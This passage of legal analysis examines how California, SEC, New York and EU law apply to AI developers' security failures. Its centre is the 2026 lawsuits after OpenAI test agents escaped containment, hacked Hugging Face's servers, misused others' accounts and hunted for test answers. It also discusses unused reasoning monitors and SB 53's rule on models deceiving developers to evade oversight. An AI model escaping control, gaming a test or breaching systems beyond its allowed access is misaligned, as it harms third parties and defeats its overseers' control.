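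The California Supreme Court has read the requirement that a plaintiff have lost money or property fairly generously. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), it held that people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they wouldn't have bought them otherwise. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of its developer's security promises could make the same argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the court held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to fighting the insurer's policy. That ruling makes it easier for nonprofits to sue AI developers.

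Private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) can get an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages. If an escaped model breaks into a company's servers, the company may well have the right to sue because it spent money on investigators. It couldn't recover that money under the UCL, because the developer never received it, but it could ask for an order requiring better containment. Such an order is useful to a victim whose negligence claim may fail under the economic loss rule. The family of a patient killed in an attack using a stolen model would get no compensation under the UCL.

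Only government lawyers can collect penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation. California's attorney general is seeking that amount per violation in the suit filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

### What counts as one violation

The UCL doesn't define a violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how a court counts them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. The table uses 80 incidents. Its last two rows are invented to show other ways of counting.

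| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident not disclosed | 53 | $132,500 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each day a misleading safety statement stays online, for a year | 365 | $912,500 |
| Each misled customer, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each total could double.

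California courts have counted violations in several ways when setting penalties. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, brought under a false-advertising statute with a similar penalty, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled, regardless of how many false statements that person had heard. In a case over Overstock's misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted violations by the day and imposed about $6.8 million, which an appeals court upheld in 2017. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted misleading communications, such as brochures, and imposed $1,250 for each. After appeal, the penalties totaled $302 million.

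How violations are counted tends to depend on the accusation. If the state says that poor containment was unfair, it would naturally count the escapes, which may number only a few dozen. If it says that the developer misled the public about containment, it can argue for counting readers or customers. A developer could therefore owe thousands of times more for describing its safeguards inaccurately than for letting them fail, which gives it another reason to publish less. A judge would probably stay far below the maximum in the table's last row. The judge must consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted and what the defendant can afford, and the state and federal constitutions forbid excessive fines.

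### Statements to investors

A publicly traded developer also has to be careful about what it tells investors. The best-known case involved the software company SolarWinds, which discovered in December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to its Orion product. The code could have given them access to thousands of its customers, and most experts blame Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a security chief.

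The SEC argued that SolarWinds had misled investors about its security, and that its weak security broke the rule that listed companies must have adequate internal accounting controls. The second theory would have turned the accounting rule into a general duty for listed companies to be secure. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected it in July 2024 because accounting controls are about the integrity of financial transactions.

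The judge also dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts, calling those statements "non-actionable corporate puffery". Only the claims over a security statement on the company's website survived, because the statement described specific practices for passwords and access. *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the judge's view that, if the SEC's allegations were true, those descriptions were "materially misleading by a wide margin".

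The evidence was weaker than the allegations. In 2025 the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had enforced password complexity and assigned access by role, as its statement claimed. The two sides reached a tentative settlement that July but never completed it. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case permanently. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and made no admissions. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) states that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

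Judge Engelmayer's opinion doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests which statements are risky. A developer can probably tell the public that it takes security seriously, but a specific claim, such as that nobody has standing access to its model weights, could expose it to liability if the claim is false. Shareholders can also sue without waiting for the SEC. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay its shareholders $26 million for losses on their shares, but that settlement doesn't compensate the people whose systems the attackers entered.

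Since December 2023 the SEC has also required listed companies to describe in each annual report how they manage cybersecurity risks and how the board oversees this, under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure rules. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay, though the US attorney general can postpone the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Neither rule requires any particular level of security.

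These rules have mattered more for frontier AI since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were already subject to them. Anthropic's first annual report should be due in early 2027, and the SEC or shareholders could sue if it describes the company's security falsely. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the theft would almost certainly be material, and the company would have to disclose it within days of deciding that it was. The disclosure would give some warning to hospitals and others who might later be attacked with the stolen copy.

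Item 1.05 applies less clearly to model escapes. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. If a model under test broke into someone else's network without harming its developer's, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report under this item.

In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or greatly narrow both rules. They complained that no other kind of risk has its own disclosure requirement, according to the securities-law blog Free Writings & Perspectives. The request itself, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), also seeks the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States. One SEC commissioner, Mark Uyeda, has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential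 Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed that November, covers executives' pay and would not change Item 106, so Anthropic will probably have to write its first annual report under the existing cybersecurity rules.

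## The 2026 lawsuits over OpenAI's escaped test agents

Between September and November 2026, nonprofit groups and the State of California filed three lawsuits in the San Francisco Superior Court over how AI companies develop and test their models. All three rely on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. The court does not appear to have ruled in any of them by early December, so the accusations remain unproved. But OpenAI and Hugging Face have both described the break-in and agree on most of what happened.

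### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that it ran the tests without all the safeguards it gives customers' models, to find out what the models could do. It had not given them internet access, but the containment failed. Hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, got online, pooled what they found and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

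| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out the internal system, which it then repairs |
| July 8 | The tests have resumed, and agents are online again |
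| July 10 to 12 | Agents get into Hugging Face and spread across its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. OpenAI said agents also used other people's accounts on four other services.

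The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. It had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the activity. That fits the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, but OpenAI was much slower to recognise its part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found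 out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By July 20, nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Two admissions in OpenAI's account are likely to matter most in court. One is that in late May an internal team saw agents getting online, although OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance. The other is that OpenAI had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident.

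### Letters and subpoenas

State officials acted before any private plaintiff did. In a press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General announced on August 3 that 15 states had written to OpenAI. They asked it to preserve relevant documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of tests that led to the hacking until it could show they were under control. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken state and federal consumer-protection and privacy laws.

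The letter did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. To get documents that a company won't hand over voluntarily, a state needs an investigation and usually subpoenas. Alabama opened an investigation on August 24, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and California opened another. California had to use subpoenas because its reporting law for frontier developers did not cover the incident. In November the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI has not published its side of the dispute in any detail. A judge can order a company to comply with a subpoena.

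Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. On September 28, it asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

### A computer crime without a human hacker

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI the next day. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case seems to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems.

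LASST's main claim is that OpenAI broke the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of California's Penal Code. The statute makes it a crime to access someone else's computer "knowingly and without permission", or to cause someone or something else to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and planted a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code).

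Section 502 also lets the owner of a computer sue for compensation, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. The economic loss rule may prevent a hacked company such as Hugging Face from recovering that cost in a negligence suit. Hugging Face has three years to sue under Section 502 but has not done so. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face works with the large AI developers, and OpenAI has since given it access to special models for defenders, so it has commercial reasons to avoid a dispute.

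LASST does not own any of the computers, so it cannot use section 502 directly. It sued under the UCL, which treats a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. The California Supreme Court allowed a similar suit in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), where a private group sued a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute banning those sales gave private groups no right to sue.

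OpenAI has described the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". When a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused it harm, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this section, OpenAI could have argued that the agents chose their target independently and that it was not responsible for their choice.

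Under the section, a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the law it sues under. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, and LASST lost only some of its staff's time.

LASST's case is weakest on whether OpenAI acted "knowingly". In California criminal law, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know the conduct is illegal. LASST therefore has to show that OpenAI knew its systems were getting into someone else's computers, but not that OpenAI knew this violated section 502.

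LASST could try to prove this from the agents' own records. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and another, which refused to take part, called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written the first comment and carried on, a court might well attribute that knowledge to the company. But the law does this because employees are the company's legal agents, and the Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of its user. A court would have to go beyond the Restatement to hold that OpenAI knew what its models had written in logs that nobody was reading. Section 1714.46 would not settle the matter, because it removes a defence and the plaintiff would still have to prove knowledge.

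LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A person must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. California courts need not follow that definition when they apply their own statute, but LASST may have to prove as much. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in late May and restarted the tests in July. Unless emails or messages show that someone suspected an attack on outsiders and chose not to look, the staff's conduct resembles negligence more than deliberate avoidance.

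Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to blaming the technology. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a good reason not to treat the break-in as an event outside human control, but it shows only that OpenAI knowingly ran a risky test, not that it knowingly entered Hugging Face's servers.

LASST's other claim avoids this difficulty, since a business practice can be unfair even if the company did not know what would result. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz lists the practices LASST complains of, including disabling the agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. The claim implies a fairly sensible security standard for tests, under which a developer would have to consider what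 its agents might do when they get stuck. OpenAI's finding about the 198 unsolved tasks supports LASST on that point.

OpenAI measured a more than hundredfold drop in agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. It could still argue that a test with every safeguard on would not have shown what the models can do, which it needed to know before deciding which safeguards to apply. That argument does not explain the lack of monitoring, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would not have changed the test's result.

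Standing is another problem for LASST. A private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the break-in, and gave three such briefings. In the doctors' association's case against Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time, an estimated 200 to 250 hours, as long as it was spent countering a threat to the organisation's mission and not preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST briefs people about dangerous AI anyway. LASST has a better chance in state court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot establish standing in federal court simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

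LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. The order would mostly repeat the statute. It would also leave the central question open, because OpenAI could argue after another escape that it had not known about that one either, although the order would make that argument harder to repeat.

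OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and said it had taken several steps in response, but described LASST's lawsuit as "completely without merit".

### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their lawyers include LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, and the firm that worked with LASST on its suit against OpenAI. The nonprofits' suit asks for far more than LASST's, seeking a court order to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

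The suit relies only on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs name five practices they consider unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No California statute forbids either of these by name, so the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that the practices break a more general law or are unfair.

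The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the defendants. They quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A plaintiff can normally use a defendant's own statements against it, and these would make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. But they are estimates of what AI in general might eventually do, and none describes a specific act by Google or Meta in 2026 that broke the law.

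The incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph are more concrete. They include the Hugging Face break-in, the false report to the Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and a case in which an agent got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote counts. All of these involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so against the other defendants the plaintiffs would have to rely more on arguing that building such models is dangerous in itself.

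The plaintiffs argue that nobody can reliably control these systems, so they propose a security standard that requires a company to be able to control a model before building it. By their own argument, no developer can meet that standard. A negligence court would ask whether the burden of a particular precaution was smaller than the harm it would prevent. Here the precaution is to stop work, and the burden includes losing every benefit the new models would have brought. A judge would have to weigh AI's entire future value against its entire future danger, and the two sides' expert witnesses could disagree by many orders of magnitude.

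Standing may be harder to establish than in LASST's case. The four groups were not hacked, and each will need some loss of its own that it can trace to the practices it wants stopped. A group that spent staff time responding to the Hugging Face incident could connect that time to OpenAI, but would have much more difficulty connecting it to Meta.

A bond requirement would also be a practical obstacle if the groups asked for an order before trial. California normally requires private parties, but not state governments, to post a bond when they win a preliminary injunction. The bond compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been a mistake. The bond for halting five of the world's richest AI programmes could be more than any charity could raise.

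No defendant had filed a response by November 13. Amodei had separately argued that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, and the companies will presumably argue the same in court. The suit is probably more useful as political pressure while a newly elected Congress considers regulation than as a claim likely to win at trial.

### The state's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. Unlike the nonprofits, the state does not have to show any loss. It seeks UCL penalties, an injunction and an order of abatement, which requires a defendant to end a public nuisance.

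The state's main accusations are that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, broke its own internal policies, and misled customers and the public by assuring them that it kept its tests under strict control. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that a "rogue" AI was to blame.

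OpenAI has confirmed that the monitors were not running, that agents had gone online weeks earlier, and that on July 19 agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. Nobody outside the company and the attorney general's office can yet check the claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies or has a culture that puts growth first. Even if it did break its policies, American courts do not usually treat a company's own rules as the legal standard of care.

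The accusation that OpenAI misled the public depends on exactly what it promised. A court could dismiss a phrase such as "robust monitoring" as puffery, as the SolarWinds judge did with similarly vague reassurances. A statement that OpenAI monitored every test would be harder to dismiss, because the company has since acknowledged that it did not monitor them all.

OpenAI will probably point out that it had tested its containment and that the agents got out by using flaws nobody knew about. That defence would be strong for most companies but is weaker here, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to find unknown flaws. A careful tester would have planned for the chance that they would find some in the test environment. The state can also point to the warning signs in May. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but did not print any in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking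 spree* (2026).

### Is an escaped agent a public nuisance?

Public nuisance is the most unusual part of the state's case. California defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are factory fumes and blocked roads. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and a court decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. Negligence law uses a similar balancing test, but in a nuisance case the state does not have to find an injured person and can ask for a court order instead of damages.

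States have tried to extend nuisance to dangerous products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was poisonous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing it. The appeals court limited the fund to older houses, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them.

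That objection does not help OpenAI, which was running the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Like a factory owner with a polluting chimney, and unlike a manufacturer that has sold its paint, OpenAI still controlled the source of the harm. Nuisance would be harder to apply to stolen model weights, because a thief controls the copy.

OpenAI has a better argument about the number of people affected. The known victims are a handful of organisations, and Hugging Face found only limited damage. The state answers that the next escape could hit anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection, and that governments and businesses are having to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they usually want more than a possibility. The 80 incidents could make the threat look real if the state can show that many of them reached outside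 systems. To show that, it will need the documents it says OpenAI is withholding.

The state's claim is easier to prove than LASST's in one important respect. In *ConAgra*, the companies had to know that lead paint was dangerous, but not that it would poison a particular child. If a court applied that standard to OpenAI, the state would have to show that the company knew it was running a dangerous test. OpenAI has been warning about AI-driven cyberattacks for years, and it ran the test to measure AI's ability to carry them out.

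An abatement order could also cover costs that negligence law leaves third parties to bear. The hospital in the earlier hypothetical, for example, could not recover in negligence what it spent strengthening its network after a weight theft. A court that adopted the *ConAgra* approach in an escape case could in principle make the developer pay into a fund for such work. The fund could cover only future work, because the appeals court in *ConAgra* treated abatement as a way to remove a hazard, not as compensation for money already spent. Extending that approach from lead paint in identifiable houses to the defences of every connected computer would be a large step, and a judge would want some way to decide which defences OpenAI's agents had made necessary.

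### Could a judge supervise model tests?

All three suits ask a judge to control how a company develops or tests AI, and some judges will be reluctant to do that. California courts can decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to do a regulator's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to decide whether a group of nursing homes had enough staff, because the judge would have had to take over the job of the state's health department. Five years later, in *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco*, another appeals court allowed a similar case to proceed, partly because the legislature had given residents a right to sue.

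A request to halt frontier development seems very likely to meet this objection. The objection is weaker against the state's case, because the attorney general is a public officer enforcing the statute. Also, no California agency licenses or inspects model tests, so a judge who stepped aside would leave the work undone, unlike the judge in *Alvarado*, who left it to someone else.

Any order would also have to be specific enough to enforce, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD. A court could base an order on the monitoring and 30-minute rules that OpenAI adopted in August without inventing engineering standards, and such an order could hardly be called impossible to follow.

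On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Rather than review server logs, a judge could require the evaluators to report to the court. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an order limited to pre-release testing might miss the most dangerous work.

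OpenAI's reforms could also be its best defence against an injunction. California courts issue injunctions to prevent future wrongs, and may refuse if the defendant has stopped in good faith and is unlikely to start again. The dates of the 80 incidents therefore matter. Several of the best-known ones happened before the August reforms, including an attack on the software library RubyGems in May and an agent's entry into an Australian health portal in June. If nearly all the incidents happened before the reforms, OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problem, but the state has a much stronger case for an order if agents were still escaping in October.

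A court may be most likely to become involved through a settlement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI already has a binding agreement with Bonta's office from its 2025 restructuring, which includes security commitments and a committee to review the safety of each model. The state has not listed a breach of that agreement among its claims. If OpenAI accepted the August rules as part of a court judgment, it could no longer loosen them on its own.

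## Statutes written for frontier developers

Any order in the three San Francisco lawsuits would have to rest on laws that legislators wrote for other businesses. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws specifically for companies that train the most capable models, and all three laws cover security. The two American laws require developers to write, publish and follow their own security plans. The European law requires a level of protection but defines it loosely.

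| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 55 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has some connection to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
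| Duty on security | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | Ensure "adequate" protection |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office that makes rules and receives reports | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

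An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model. None of the three laws gives an injured person a right to damages.

### California's duty to follow a plan

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Two of these are protecting unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and managing catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around its oversight.

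SB 53 doesn't list any controls. A developer whose plan for securing its weights consisted only of passwords and locked doors would comply if it described the plan accurately and followed it. It could weaken the plan later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The scope of the weights item is also a little unclear, because the statute doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally covers any weights that the public can't download, including those behind a paid chatbot, but a developer might argue that it covers only models not yet on sale.

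SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. Previously, an outsider could use the framework only as evidence. The law also forbids materially false statements about the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier hypothetical, a control that guards the weights costs $50 million a year, so a developer that promised the control and then quietly dropped it would save far more than it would pay in penalties, unless a court counted many violations. The statute doesn't specify how to count them.

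The indirect effects could be larger. Someone injured with a stolen model could argue that the developer's breach of its framework also violated a statute and was therefore negligence per se. That would avoid the rule from *Fonda* that a company's own manual doesn't set the legal standard. The developer would answer that the legislature was worried about catastrophes, not harms like one patient's death in a hospital. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

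A nonprofit might also try to enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, but the statute doesn't expressly rule out other suits, and it preserves remedies under other laws. The California Supreme Court allowed a similar suit in the case about cigarette sales to minors. A plaintiff that had lost money could ask for an order making a developer follow its published plan. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 can be enforced this way.

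Complying with SB 53 doesn't shield a developer from a negligence suit, because the statute leaves all other legal duties in place. The legislature also found that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding doesn't give anyone a right to sue, but judges consider public policy when they decide whether a duty of care exists, so a person hurt by a stolen model could cite it to argue that the developer owed them one.

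### Why California didn't require a report of the break-in

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
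2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, but they injured nobody, took no model weights from OpenAI, and did far less than $1 billion in damage at Hugging Face. That leaves only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test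 to measure hacking. The state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting a flaw in its software, and that they made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The definition also leaves out most thefts. If an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. In the hospital example, the duty to report would arise only after the patient died, a year after the theft, and only if the developer learned that the attackers had used its model. A report wouldn't warn other hospitals directly, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

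SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of a critical incident, which includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what their employer must report. The protected employees are those whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger. An engineer on OpenAI's safety staff who saw agents on the internet in May might have qualified, though it would have been hard to know then how dangerous they were.

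A narrow definition keeps the state from receiving many minor reports and gives companies less reason to avoid tests that might go wrong. But it also means that nobody outside the companies can tell how often models escape. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which may only mean that those two were more open than their rivals.

### New York's revision

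New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. Its superseded definitions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, required a developer's plan to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against sophisticated attackers. Under them, the theft or escape of model weights, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", was a reportable incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside that wording.

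Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, copies most of California's text. It drops the word "reasonable" from the description of cybersecurity protections and makes thefts reportable only if they lead to death or injury. Removing the standard altogether is an odd way to cure vagueness, since New York now gives developers even less idea of how much security is enough.

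MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several provisions from the earlier version of the act survived. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's law also bars private suits under the statute and lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a thief, was responsible for the harm.

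The biggest difference is the regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from the large developers, can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The department already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers, so it has experience turning a general duty into a list of controls. It could try to restore a duty to report thefts, but developers would object that the legislature had deliberately removed it.

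### Europe's required level of protection

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and the physical infrastructure behind it. A developer can therefore violate Article 55 even while following its own plan, if that plan is inadequate.

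The fines are also on a different scale, with a maximum of €600 million for the developer in the earlier example with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement, and its enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began in August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

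The AI Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives it some content. Its security commitment is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the text. A company that signs the Code must first set a Security Goal, which names the attackers it means to keep out. These must include outside criminals and the company's own insiders. The company must then use a list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the measures against insiders:

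- background checks on anyone who can read or change the unreleased weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks for tampering in the training data

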